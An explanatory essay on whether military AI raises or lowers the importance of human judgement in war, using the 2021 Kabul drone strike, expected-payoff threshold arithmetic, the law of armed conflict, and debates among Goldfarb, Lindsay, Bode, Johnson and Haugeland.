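# Does military AI make human judgement in war more or less important?

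## What is being decided in war, and what does "human judgement" mean?

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use to find patterns in data, estimate what they cannot observe directly, and propose or carry out actions. Its uses range from scheduling aircraft repairs to selecting people and vehicles to attack. Some scholars and officers argue that human judgement matters more once machines do the analysis. Others argue that judgement moves elsewhere or shrinks to a formality. The two sides do not always mean the same thing by "judgement", and breaking a single decision into its parts shows why.

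### A strike in Kabul

On 29 August 2021, during the American evacuation of Afghanistan, a US drone fired one Hellfire missile at a white Toyota Corolla in Kabul. The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. General Kenneth McKenzie, then head of US Central Command, described the day almost minute by minute at a press briefing (transcript in CENTCOM's *General Kenneth F. McKenzie Jr. Commander of U.S. Central Command*, 2021).

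Three days earlier, an attack by ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, had killed 13 US service members and more than 100 civilians at the airport, and commanders expected another. In the 36 hours before the strike, they received more than 60 reports of imminent threats. Some of the reports conflicted, but a white Corolla appeared in them repeatedly. At 8.52 that morning, a white Corolla stopped at a compound that analysts had linked to ISIS-K. The strike cell, the team running the operation, followed the car for eight hours and watched men load it with what they took for explosives. When the driver, an aid worker named Zemari Ahmadi, parked in a courtyard about three kilometres from the airport, the strike cell fired.

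Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, break a decision like this into data, prediction, judgement and action. Data is the information that comes in, which here was the drone video and the 60 reports. Prediction, in the statistical sense, fills in missing information about the present as well as the future, so the strike cell was predicting when it estimated whether the car carried a bomb and whether anyone else was in the courtyard. Judgement is deciding what is worth doing. Here that meant deciding how bad it would be to let a bomb reach the airport, how bad it would be to kill a family by mistake, and how sure the cell had to be before striking. The action was firing the missile, with its fuse set to detonate inside the car to limit the harm around it.

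The Air Force inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, attributed the failure mainly to the prediction. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that he thought the intelligence was probably sound but the analysts had wrongly tied it to that house and that car. Confirmation bias contributed. The attackers of 26 August had used a computer bag, so when the analysts saw one change hands on the 29th, they took it as corroboration. The judgement was in choosing the standard of proof, which could not be worked out from drone footage. McKenzie said that the cell had struck on "reasonable certainty", under rules for self-defence, and that he expected later strikes in Afghanistan to face a higher standard, which he called a policy matter.

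In ordinary speech, "judgement" includes prediction. For example, an officer who says that in her judgement the car is hostile is making a prediction. In the narrower sense, judgement means deciding which outcomes are better or worse, by how much, and which actions are never allowed.

### Payoffs and thresholds

Judgement of this kind can be expressed in numbers. In *Machine Learning and Life-and-Death Decisions on the Battlefield* (2021), DeWees, Umphres and Tung, all Air Force officers, propose that a commander give each outcome a score, or payoff. A full set of payoffs is a utility function. Suppose she gives 1,000 points to destroying an enemy aircraft carrier and minus 500 to losing a fighter jet. She should then be indifferent between destroying one carrier without loss and destroying two at the cost of two jets, since both total 1,000. If she strongly prefers one of them, the numbers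 do not yet express her values. Algorithms, with occasional human help, would list the options, the possible outcomes and the probability of each, while people would do the scoring. Each payoff is then multiplied by its probability, the results are added up for each option, and the option with the highest total is chosen.

Applied to a suspicious car, the same arithmetic produces a threshold, the level of confidence above which a force acts. Let *p* be the probability that the car carries a bomb, *B* the value of stopping a real bomb, and *C* the cost of destroying an innocent car and the people in it. Striking beats holding fire when *pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which is to say when *p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*). If the two count equally, the threshold is 50 per cent. If killing the innocent counts nine times as heavily, it is 90 per cent. A better sensor changes *p*, while the threshold moves only when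 somebody's values do. (The sketch leaves out bystanders and the option of watching for longer, and both mattered in Kabul.)

### Distinction, proportionality and precaution

International humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in war, limits the values commanders may act on. Under the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, those who plan or carry out an attack have three basic duties. Distinction requires them to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack when the civilian harm they expect would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. Precaution requires constant care to spare civilians. Attackers must do what is feasible to verify the target, choose means that reduce incidental harm, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not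 military or that the harm would be excessive.

Distinction depends heavily on prediction, although someone still has to decide how much doubt is tolerable. Proportionality is almost entirely a matter of judgement, because the treaty gives no formula for weighing civilian lives against military advantage. Precaution covers how data is gathered and how the attack is carried out. In Kabul the cell waited until the car was stationary, yet Said found that a careful study of the video showed physical evidence of a child at the compound two minutes before the launch. He still found no violation of law. The legal test is generally what a commander could reasonably conclude from the information available at the time, so a decision can be lawful even if it rests on a false prediction.

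### Where AI enters

Officers tend to know the four components as US Air Force colonel John Boyd's OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act). Data corresponds to observing, prediction to orienting, and judgement to deciding. Goldfarb and Lindsay concede that real headquarters run the steps in parallel and constantly return to earlier ones, but they find the scheme useful for ordering the history of automation. Machines first took over parts of acting, when industrial armies mechanised movement and firepower. Digital sensors and networks then automated much of observing, and machine learning is now doing the same for orienting.

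*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) surveys military systems and suggests that AI is now used in all four steps. For observing, the company Primer sells software that it says removes music and interference from intercepted audio, then translates and summarises the Russian speech. For orienting, vision models label tanks and aircraft in live video, and Lavender, an Israeli system, scores individuals by how likely they are to pose a threat. For acting, the South Korean Cheongeom anti-tank missile carries an algorithm, trained on more than 800,000 image frames, that can lock on to a fixed target without its operator.

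Machine prediction and human judgement are hard to separate in decision-making. Some systems generate courses of action and rank them. A ranking already includes payoffs, because a person or a training process has settled whether a quick strike that puts bystanders in more danger ranks above or below a slower one that puts them in less. An analysis from CSIS, a Washington research institute, predicts that the line between prediction and judgement will blur for both organisational and psychological reasons.

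How the output is used matters as much as the step at which software enters. A decision-support system analyses data and recommends targets or actions to a person who decides. Militaries have had such systems since the 1970s, starting with hand-built decision trees. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, distinguishes descriptive uses, which organise what sensors and databases hold, from predictive uses, which estimate what is likely, and prescriptive uses, which advise on what to do. Many uses do not involve choosing targets. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has studied how decision support could speed up ammunition resupply and the 72-hour cycle for planning air sorties.

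An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Such weapons are decades old too, and AI mainly widens the range of targets and settings they can handle. Wood and colleagues think the main worry with autonomous weapons is reliability. With software that nominates targets, they also worry that people may hand over the decision about who lives or dies while formally keeping it.

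AI agents work on both sides of this division. These are systems built on a language model that plan steps, use tools and pursue a goal with little human direction. Friar and Payne (2025), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish agents from earlier AI by this capacity to analyse, decide and act with minimal intervention. In January 2026 the Pentagon announced an "Agent Network" to support commanders "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (quoted in *Startup debuts agentic AI assistant for war*, Washington Technology, 2026). The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result.

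The Department of War's launch announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds, but do not themselves select or strike targets. On that description the network is decision support, though nothing in the technology limits an agent to advising. In *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, Tucker (2026) reported continuing concern about how much power such agents have and who governs them.

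### In, on and out of the loop

Another set of terms describes the person's role in an attack. With a human "in the loop", a person must approve each attack. This was the case in Kabul, where people both designated the car as a threat and released the missile.

With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Bode notes that the person often has limited time to do so. A test by the German firm Helsing comes close to this arrangement. Its Centaur software flew a Saab Gripen fighter and handled the air combat against another Gripen flown by a pilot, while a person on board the software-flown jet supervised.

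When humans are out of the loop, nobody approves or oversees the individual attack. The Israeli Harpy, a weapon that homes in on radar, picks its final target within limits that its designers and operators set before launch. An attack can also begin with a human in the loop and end without one. Ukrainian manufacturers sell "last mile" modules that let a drone finish its attack after jamming has cut the link to the pilot.

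The language of "the loop" focuses attention on the last moment before force is used. In Kabul, people made the final decision, but this did not prevent the mistake because the wrong inference had been made hours earlier. Bode argues more generally that a person at the end of a process may have no real influence, and that thinking in terms of the loop distracts from earlier stages such as preparing data.

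### What "important" can mean

A claim that AI makes human judgement more or less important could be about any of four things. The first is the value of good judgement, meaning how much better the result is when people judge well rather than badly. The second is the number of decisions people actually take. The third is the reach of each human decision, meaning how much it affects. The fourth is responsibility, meaning how much people have to answer for.

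The number of decisions humans make and the number of targets each decision affects can move in opposite directions. In a hypothetical headquarters, 20 officers each assess five possible targets a day, making 100 decisions that each settle the fate of one target. The headquarters then acquires a system that scores 1,000 candidates a day, and its commander orders strikes on everything that scores above 0.9. The commander's single decision replaces the officers' 100 and settles the fate of 1,000 candidates rather than one.

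Good judgement has also become more valuable in the decision people still make, which is where to set the threshold. Suppose that the scores are accurate probabilities and that 100 candidates a day fall between 0.8 and 0.9. A commander who carelessly lowers the threshold from 0.9 to 0.8 adds 100 strikes a day, of which between 10 and 20 will on average hit the wrong target. A careless officer under the old arrangement could get at most five wrong. Responsibility is also harder to assign, because the commander signed for every strike without examining any of the targets, and the officers who used to examine them no longer do.

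Practice is less clear-cut than this, since officers usually still approve target nominations one by one. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) relays the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson's account of an artillery targeter who found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as the American platform Maven offered him potential targets. The two camps disagree partly over whether each click counts as a decision.

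### The two positions

Goldfarb, an economist, and Lindsay, a political scientist, are the main proponents of the view that judgement becomes more important, which they developed further in *Prediction and Judgment* (2021). They argue that as machines make prediction easier, the things that must accompany it become more valuable, above all good data and clear judgement, and that both are scarce in war. A machine may optimise a goal better than a person can, but it does not understand why the goal matters or when it stops mattering. They expect machines to fully automate many tasks in logistics and administration, where data is plentiful and aims are settled, and people to keep a lasting advantage in strategy and command. Junior personnel would face more political and moral choices than before, and adversaries would have more reason to attack a force's judgement through disinformation, subversion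 and poisoned data. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, Brenner (2025) comes to a related conclusion about strategy, that AI will improve short-term political forecasts but leaders cannot rely on it for judgement.

Bode takes the opposing view, arguing that when people and AI systems work together, the capacity to choose is distributed between them, so the work does not divide cleanly into machine prediction and human judgement. People under pressure are prone to automation bias, which means relying on a machine's recommendation more than the evidence warrants, and the machine's influence can grow without anyone having ordered it. On this account, a person may remain formally in charge while the important decisions are made by designers or determined by settings, data or the pace of the process. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics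 warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses made a version of this argument to Congress in September 2026, testifying that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control.

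## Why might better prediction make human judgement more valuable?

### Bread and butter

Economists call two goods complements when people use them together, so that a fall in the price of one raises demand for the other. Goldfarb and Lindsay give the example of bread and butter. When bread gets cheaper, people buy more of it and want more butter. If two goods are substitutes, a fall in the price of one lowers demand for the other, as when cars replaced horses.

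They argue that machine learning has made prediction easier, so armed forces will make many more predictions. Each prediction needs data, and it is useful only once somebody has decided what to do about the possible answers. Data and judgement should therefore both become more valuable. A force that buys good software but has poor data, or cannot agree on what it wants, will gain little from it.

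The reasoning comes from business economics. In *Prediction Machines* (2018), Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb illustrate it with the weather. Knowing the chance of rain does not help someone who has not worked out how much he likes staying dry and hates carrying an umbrella. They wrote that only people can supply this part of a decision, because only people can express how rewarding one action is compared with another.

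Goldfarb and Lindsay find a similar pattern in military history. Militaries once made up for inaccurate weapons by using more firepower, first in musket volleys and later in area bombing. Guided munitions let smaller forces do the same work, but those forces needed more elaborate command to choose targets and coordinate attacks, so human work shifted to those tasks.

They claim that good judgement gains value, which could happen even if people made fewer decisions. But in a passage from their later article, reprinted on the security and technology website OODA Loop, they call the overall effect on decision-making "indeterminate", because an organisation that predicts more will not necessarily perform better.

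### Four kinds of task

Some tasks need little judgement while they are being carried out. Goldfarb and Lindsay sort military tasks by whether relevant data is plentiful and whether people can define a good result in advance.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Defined judgement** | Machines have the advantage: logistics and administration | Automation is risky: targeting errors |
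| **Difficult judgement** | People and machines work together: intelligence and planning | People have the advantage: strategy and command |

Ordering spare parts is a typical logistics task. Years of records show which parts fail and when, and nobody disputes that aircraft should not sit idle for lack of a part. Intelligence analysis also has plenty of data, but a report that mattered last week may not matter once the mission changes, so people have to guide the software and check its results. Strategy and command have few comparable past cases, and governments and their allies disagree about aims.

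Targeting can combine a clear goal with bad information. A commander may order a weapon to destroy every tank in a valley even though its designers had little data on how tanks and tractors look in that terrain. The weapon may then hit civilians or friendly troops. The Kabul strike resembles this case, although people made the predictions. The strike cell had eight hours of video and a standard for when to fire, but very little of the video helped show what was in the car.

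A task can move from one row of the table to another. A headquarters can turn a difficult judgement into a defined one by issuing a rule, such as a fixed number of civilian deaths it will accept for a given type of target. The moral question is as hard as before, but the software can now proceed without anyone considering it.

### What judgement is worth as prediction improves

The expected payoff of an action *a* is Σ *p*(*s*) × *u*(*a*, *s*), summed over the possible states of the world *s*, where *p*(*s*) is the probability of each state and *u*(*a*, *s*) is the payoff from taking the action in that state. The best action is the one with the highest expected payoff.

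For a strike on a vehicle, this gives the same threshold as for the Kabul car. Striking is better than holding fire when *p*, the probability that the vehicle is hostile, exceeds *C*/(*B* + *C*). *B* is now the gain from hitting any hostile vehicle, *C* is the loss from hitting a civilian one, and holding fire has a value of zero.

Suppose a force faces 100 vehicles, 50 of them hostile. A lenient commander thinks that hitting a civilian vehicle is twice as bad as hitting a hostile one is good (*C* = 2*B*), so she strikes when the probability that a vehicle is hostile is above two-thirds. A strict commander thinks it is nine times as bad (*C* = 9*B*), so he strikes only when the probability is above 0.9.

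If a useless predictor scores every vehicle at 0.5, neither commander strikes anything, so their disagreement makes no difference. A better predictor scores 20 vehicles at 0.95, 30 at 0.8 and 50 at 0.14. The lenient commander then strikes 50 vehicles, of which on average 7 are civilian, while the strict commander strikes 20, of which on average 1 is civilian. With a perfect predictor, both strike exactly the 50 hostile vehicles, so their disagreement again makes no difference.

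| Predictor | Strikes if *C* = 2*B* | Strikes if *C* = 9*B* | Loss from using the lenient threshold when *C* is really 9*B* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useless | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Good but imperfect | 50 (7 civilian) | 20 (1 civilian) | 30*B* |
| Perfect | 50 (0 civilian) | 50 (0 civilian) | 0 |

The last column shows the loss from bad judgement. If *C* is really 9*B*, striking the top 50 vehicles brings a benefit of 43*B* and harm of 63*B*, a net loss of 20*B*. Striking only the top 20 brings a benefit of 19*B* and harm of 9*B*, a net gain of 10*B*. Choosing the wrong threshold therefore loses 30*B* with the good predictor and nothing with the other two. Judging how bad each kind of error is matters most when prediction is good but imperfect, so cheaper and better prediction raises the value of this kind of judgement only up to a point.

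The example leaves out some choices that matter when the predictor is useless or perfect. Given the useless predictor's scores, a commander who set *C* below *B* would strike all 100 vehicles. Somebody still has to decide whether the hostile vehicles are worth destroying, even with a perfect predictor.

In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) apply the same arithmetic to a doctor. They multiply the probability of a correct diagnosis by the gain from the right treatment, and the probability of a wrong diagnosis by the harm from the wrong one. They assume that the gain is larger than the harm, so their doctor always gives a treatment once she has found one. For commanders who give heavy weight to civilian deaths, the harm from a wrong decision is larger than the gain from a right one, so a prediction that is more likely right than wrong may still not justify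 acting.

### Why prediction in war may stay imperfect

Lindsay (2023) argues in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* that war destroys the conditions that make commercial AI work. Companies rely on institutions, the shared rules that let people act together, such as data standards, enforceable contracts and agreed ways of deciding an organisation's goals. A ride-hailing firm can automate route-finding and billing because it has standard maps and records of many earlier trips, but it still relies on the driver to cope with a crowded street. In war, no court enforces the rules, opponents lie and hide, each war differs from the last, and people on the same side disagree about what they are fighting for.

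Lindsay revives an argument that the computer scientist David Parnas published in 1985, after resigning from an advisory panel for the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's project for an automated shield against ballistic missiles. Parnas argued that nobody could write reliable software for the system. Programmers would have to make assumptions about enemy missiles and decoys, and the enemy could change these on the day of battle. The system would also have to work the first time it was used, and nobody could test it under realistic conditions before then.

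Parnas also pointed out that military software becomes reliable in practice because people repair it in the field. The armed forces flew programmers to ships by helicopter, and soldiers in Vietnam left debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried their computers. A missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs. Parnas did not expect another 20 years of research to solve the problem, and Lindsay thinks even this estimate was too short.

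Parnas was writing about software built from explicit rules, and Lindsay grants that machine learning seems less brittle. It is still hard to prepare for an enemy who changes his behaviour. But the argument is weaker for weapons that soldiers use every day. In a long war of attrition, drone crews meet similar targets repeatedly, and programmers can correct the software between missions, a kind of repair that Parnas thought would be impossible for a missile shield.

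Lindsay also considers eight conditions for successful machine learning that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell listed in 2017, and finds most of them hard to meet in war. They include large datasets, clear feedback and a pattern that does not change quickly. He notes that AI will itself undermine this last condition if it speeds up war. Tolerance for error, another of the conditions, looks easier to meet, since commanders accept that some bombs will miss. But they accept far less error in a hostage rescue or a nuclear operation, and deciding how much to accept is itself a judgement.

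The institutional argument and the economic argument about bread and butter both conclude that people will matter, but for different reasons. The economic argument assumes that prediction becomes cheap and good. The institutional argument holds that in war it often will not, so people will still do much of the predicting. Brenner supports the institutional argument, warning that corrupted data, secrecy rules and spoofing by hostile AI systems often leave too little sound data to avoid surprise. If machines learned to cope with bad data, the institutional argument would weaken and the economic argument would at first grow stronger.

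### Down the ranks and under attack

When nobody can make a judgement in advance, someone close to the events has to make it. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect judgement to spread down the ranks. They borrow the idea of the "strategic corporal" from General Charles Krulak of the US Marines, who argued in 1999 that a junior leader's actions could have strategic consequences. With AI, this corporal would also have to read a system's predictions, work out whether the data behind them was reliable, decide whether acting on them served the mission, and reprogram the system when something unforeseen happened. Politicians would have to take an interest in technical settings, because they involve political choices.

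Goldfarb and Lindsay also see drawbacks in this. More people would be able to block or second-guess a decision, which could lead to paralysis. Responsibility could become so widely shared that nobody felt it.

They also expect enemies to deliberately make judgement harder. If a force becomes very good at solving one problem, its enemy will try to give it a different one. If an army's software can find armoured vehicles in open country, its opponent has a reason to move into apartment blocks, where every strike raises a harder moral question and may divide the army's allies.

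In *The More Dismal Science*, Lindsay (2024) gives another reason why automated forces might lead enemies to attack civilians. War is partly a test of how much each side is willing to suffer. An opponent who faces only machines cannot tell whether the other side uses them because they work well or because it fears casualties, and may attack civilians to find out. Lindsay cites research finding that militants under drone attack tended to carry out more terrorist attacks on civilians. This fits his explanation, but militants might also attack civilians out of revenge, or because they cannot reach the drones' operators.

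### Judgement fixed in advance

The comparison with butter works only while nobody finds a cheap way to make butter. Similarly, people can supply judgement with less effort by deciding once and letting machines apply the decision many times. Goldfarb and Lindsay accept that this happens. In their medical example, some diagnoses lead straight to a standard treatment, so the developer of a diagnostic system can specify the treatment beforehand and leave the individual doctor little to do. For diabetes or depression, the right treatment depends on the patient, so the doctor still has to choose.

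Likewise, a commander who fixes *C* at nine times *B* has decided about all 100 vehicles, and about every vehicle that the system scores afterwards. Goldfarb and Lindsay's account therefore implies that authority will concentrate at the top wherever commanders can specify judgement in advance. Their forecast about strategic corporals depends on there being many situations where commanders cannot do this, so that authority spreads to lower ranks.

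Lindsay thinks better prediction makes human judgement more valuable in war because that judgement is so difficult. His examples are deciding what is worth killing and dying for, and how much risk of war to accept when threatening an opponent. A government may want more power, lower costs, more influence and less uncertainty, but it cannot fully achieve all four, and no calculation settles which to put first. The stakes can also change. Lindsay suggests that if AI makes military power depend on advanced chips, Taiwan, where TSMC makes many of them, may become more important to the United States. Instructions written before that change would give Taiwan too little weight.

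Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) address this more formally with a model that separates two skills. Opportunity judgement is noticing that there is something worth doing, and payoff judgement is knowing which action suits a given situation.

In the simplest version of the model, a worker improves a piece of work in rounds. In each round she has a probability γ of spotting a worthwhile improvement, which brings a net gain of *M*. She stops the first time she fails to spot one, so her total expected gain is γ*M*/(1 − γ). This is *M* for a worker with γ = 0.5 and 4*M* for one with γ = 0.8. In this model, opportunity judgement always complements a tool that raises *M*. If the tool doubles *M* from 1 to 2, for example, the better worker's lead grows from 3 to 6. An intelligence officer who keeps noticing further questions to ask about a convoy would gain in the same way from software that answered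 each question faster.

Better prediction makes payoff judgement more valuable only if the person and the tool together become more accurate. They may not, because people who have a better tool put in less effort of their own. If a doctor relies on diagnostic software so much that her diagnoses become less accurate overall, her skill in choosing treatments is worth less, because she will apply it to the wrong illness more often. The military equivalent is an analyst who stops looking at the video because the software has already labelled it.

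Agrawal and colleagues conclude that better tools may make full automation less likely. To automate a process fully, someone has to fix the judgement beforehand, which gives up the chance for a person to exercise judgement on the spot. Better tools make that on-the-spot judgement more valuable, so more is lost by giving it up. This is plausible for planning a campaign, but much less plausible for shooting down a missile, where there is no time for anyone to notice an opportunity and even a crude rule may beat a careful person who responds too late.

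Evidence from civilian work does not yet settle whether AI raises the value of judgement. Computers widened the gap between stronger and weaker workers, while AI has often narrowed it within the firms that adopt it, though results vary. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that a new tool first helps weaker workers catch up by replacing skill in carrying out a task, and later magnifies differences in judgement. Their explanation fits both findings, but the later stage is still a forecast for AI.

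### Judgement learned from records

A second way to make judgement easier to obtain is to have machines learn it from people's past decisions. *AIs, predictions and judgment*, a post on the blog kottke.org, quotes a description of how this could work. In that description, software predicts what a person will do next and corrects itself whenever it is wrong, until it predicts the person's actions well enough to act in their place.

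The strike formula shows why this is possible. Suppose a commander's records show that she struck vehicles scored at 0.95 and held fire on those scored at 0.8. If she has been consistent, her threshold lies between the two scores, so she values avoiding a strike on a civilian vehicle at between 4 and 19 times the gain from hitting a hostile one. More decisions would narrow the range. An algorithm can therefore estimate how she weighs *B* against *C* from her choices, without asking her.

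In Justified Posteriors' *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines*, an interview given almost ten years after the book appeared, Goldfarb accepts that with enough data "you can learn to predict judgment". He credits the idea to the economist Andrea Prat, who raised it in a comment on work by Goldfarb and his co-authors. When machines learn to predict some judgements, he says, people move up to harder ones. He adds that this process may stall because there may never be enough data, people's values change, and nobody can observe what would have happened if a person had chosen differently.

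All of these limits apply strongly to war. The commander's records show that she held fire at 0.8 on an open road, but not what she would have done if the vehicle had been driving towards a hospital, or whether she now regrets some of the strikes she ordered. A system that copied her would also copy her mistakes, unless somebody had marked them.

Goldfarb's concession still changes the argument. The 2018 book held that people must supply judgement because nothing else can express the rewards. In the interview, he falls back on the claim that machines built to serve people will always depend on people to know what people want. People are then the source of the rewards, but nobody has to be present when a machine applies them. An army could meet Goldfarb's condition with a system trained on the decisions of officers who have since retired.

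In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb recall an older view that machines would keep raising the value of human labour because there would always be mental tasks left for people. Computers then blurred the line between physical and mental work. Moving on to harder judgements will likewise give people a lasting role only if those judgements do not become predictable too.

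### Where prediction stops

In *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, Johnson (2022) agrees with Goldfarb and Lindsay that AI makes people more important. However, he doubts that armed forces can separate the work into machine prediction and human judgement.

His first reason comes from Boyd's own account of the OODA loop. Goldfarb and Lindsay equate the loop's "orient" step with prediction, which fills in missing information. Boyd understood the step much more broadly. He included culture, experience and habits of thought, and believed that orientation shaped what people noticed, decided and did. If Boyd was right, a force that automates orientation also changes its decisions, even if a person still makes them.

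Johnson then lists pressures that make the distinction less clear in practice. Tired people under time pressure pass mental work to machines and trust the results too much. Organisations distort intelligence to suit their politics. Governments rush systems into service because they fear falling behind a rival. He also cites the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who argues that a system that selects what people see, without disclosing what it has left out, has power over what they think about.

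The 100 vehicles illustrate Russell's point. Suppose that the lenient commander's screen shows only vehicles scored above 0.9, because a programmer wanted to keep it uncluttered. She approves strikes on all 20 and believes that she has applied her own values. But by those values, she would also have struck the 30 vehicles scored at 0.8, and leaving them out loses 12*B*. In effect, the programmer set the threshold, perhaps without knowing that it was a moral choice.

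Goldfarb and Lindsay can reply that the distinction between prediction and judgement still helps to explain what went wrong. They never claimed that real headquarters keep the two steps separate. In the screen example, the prediction was sound but the wrong person made the judgement, and describing the fault that way requires the distinction. This answers Johnson's objection about the meaning of the terms but not his objection about who exercises judgement, because even if every decision contains a judgement, the person who approves the decision may not have made it.

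### Does the argument fit language models?

Goldfarb and Lindsay developed their argument before ChatGPT appeared, but a language model also makes predictions, since it estimates which piece of text is likely to come next. In a 2023 article, Lindsay therefore counts generative AI as a form of prediction and concludes that it automates only part of a decision.

But "prediction" has two meanings here. In the strike example, a prediction is an estimate of a fact, such as whether a vehicle is hostile. A language model predicts text, which can include a plan that ranks targets and specifies how much civilian harm is acceptable. To predict what a competent staff officer would write, the model has to reproduce her payoffs as well as her estimates. So the fact that a language model works by prediction does not show that somebody else must supply the judgement.

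Since 2025 the economists have moved some way towards this view. In Agrawal and colleagues' model, generative AI can provide aspects of both opportunity judgement and payoff judgement. In the interview, Goldfarb says he did not foresee how quickly language and coding would become prediction problems. The book's advice was to look for prediction problems inside an organisation, and he says people no longer think about using AI that way. He maintains that users still have to tell an agent what they want, check on it occasionally and correct it when it goes wrong.

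The same interview includes a disagreement about what still separates judgement from prediction. One of the hosts, Seth Benzell, imagines a system that has learned to treat umbrellas as a sign of rain and then sees protesters in Hong Kong carrying them. Goldfarb calls this a failure of prediction. For him, judgement is deciding whether it is worth spending more to avoid such failures. The other host, Andrey Fradkin, replies that a current model could look up the weather or read the news, and might already be able to decide how much checking to do. Goldfarb answers that any model will still make some errors, and that someone has to decide how to act given those errors.

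In war, deciding how much to check can determine whether people die. An AI agent that nominates a target has to stop gathering information at some point. If it could have asked for another ten minutes of drone video and did not, it has in effect weighed a delay against the chance of finding a child in the courtyard. Unless its operators gave it a rule for this, how it weighs the two comes from the model's training.

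Goldfarb argues that an organisation choosing an AI supplier also hands over some of its judgement about what matters, so he advises managers to decide what they want before they talk to vendors. Kasy (2026) argues in *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI* that most controversy about AI concerns the objective chosen for it, because people want different things and automated decisions create winners and losers. In practice, he says, the people who control the inputs to AI choose its objectives. For a military agent built on a commercial model, those people may include a company's engineers and a procurement office as well as the chain of command. Their judgement may become very valuable, while the officer who receives the agent's options may have little judgement left to exercise.

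## Why do some hold that machines have no preferences about the real world?

The usual reason given for why people, not machines, must supply the payoffs is that machines do not want anything. A chess program picks winning moves, but people don't generally think it minds losing. It lacks a real-world preference, meaning a lasting concern that the world be one way rather than another, apart from any task that people have set it.

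### The argument step by step

The argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Using force requires ranking outcomes, for example deciding whether it is worse to let a bomb through or to kill an innocent driver.
2. Such a ranking has to come from someone to whom the outcomes matter.
3. A machine has only the objectives that people gave it, and nothing matters to it.
4. So when a machine uses force, the ranking it applies is a human one.

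A landmine explodes under a tank or a school bus, so whoever laid it accepted the risk to the bus to stop the tank. Nobody thinks the mine made that choice. According to the argument, a drone that picks its own targets predicts far better than a mine, but the people who built, programmed or launched it still choose what is worth destroying.

People who accept that machines have no preferences about the real world can still disagree about whether autonomous weapons are wrong. Madock (2024), in *Robot warfare*, suggests that the philosopher Michael Robillard would see an autonomous weapon as a social construction made up of the people behind it. Robillard's article *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* concludes that these weapons are not morally problematic in principle.

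The third premise combines a claim about where a machine's objectives come from with a claim about whether anything matters to it. Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, relies on the claim about origins when he argues that restrictions in their code prevent autonomous weapons from being full ethical agents. But the fact that somebody gave a system its goals does not show that it is indifferent to them. A conscript also gets his objectives from others, and he may care a great deal about the result.

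### Optimising without knowing why

The economists' version of this view makes the smallest claim about minds. Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that setting a force's objectives and rules of engagement is a political and moral task that AI can do little to help with. They hold that even a machine that pursues those objectives well does not know why they matter.

Suppose a system has orders to stop all vehicles crossing a bridge, and overnight the two sides agree to let ambulances through. A soldier who knew the order was meant to hold off an attack would see that it no longer applied to ambulances. Goldfarb and Lindsay similarly argue that leadership helps soldiers understand why they are fighting, so that they can use their initiative.

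This claim is mainly about competence. It would be much weaker if a machine could reliably infer the purpose of an order and notice when that purpose had lapsed, even if the machine had no preferences. Language models can often explain what an order is for, but acting on that understanding in combat, with poor information and an enemy trying to deceive them, is much harder.

### "Computers don't give a damn"

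The American philosopher John Haugeland made a stronger claim, which *The Prospects for AI*, course notes from Lancaster University, summarises in his phrase "computers don't give a damn". He was discussing what a machine would need to understand language. He thought that some of what people say and write makes sense only to someone with a sense of self that experience can enlarge or diminish, and that computers have no such sense.

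Haugeland developed the idea in *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, a 2006 interview with Costas Pagondiotis. He begins with intentionality, the property of being about something. A map is about a city only because people use it that way, so its intentionality is derivative. Original intentionality does not come from anything else. Haugeland argues that a system can have original intentionality only if it can be right or wrong about things, which he thinks depends on caring about the difference. In his example, a scientist who did not care when theory and observation conflicted would not really be a scientist, and sometimes a scientist has to face giving up the whole theory.

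Haugeland thinks ethics works in a similar way. People can distinguish what they are told to do from what they ought to do, and can refuse an order, whereas a computer cannot refuse to run whichever program has the highest priority. He considers the objection that a person who refuses on grounds of conscience is also just following a higher-priority rule, and calls it "absurd, and even vile", but gives little argument against it.

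He was also thinking largely of older AI, which manipulated symbols according to explicit rules. One of his examples is the sentence "The box was in the pen", which the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel used in 1960. A translator knows that the pen is probably a playpen, because a box does not fit inside a fountain pen, and AI researchers struggled for decades to give machines this kind of common sense. Language models now handle such sentences easily, and developers did not have to make them care about the objects described. Understanding language well enough to use it has turned out to require less than many philosophers expected. Taking responsibility may require more, but the failures of early AI are no longer good evidence that it does.

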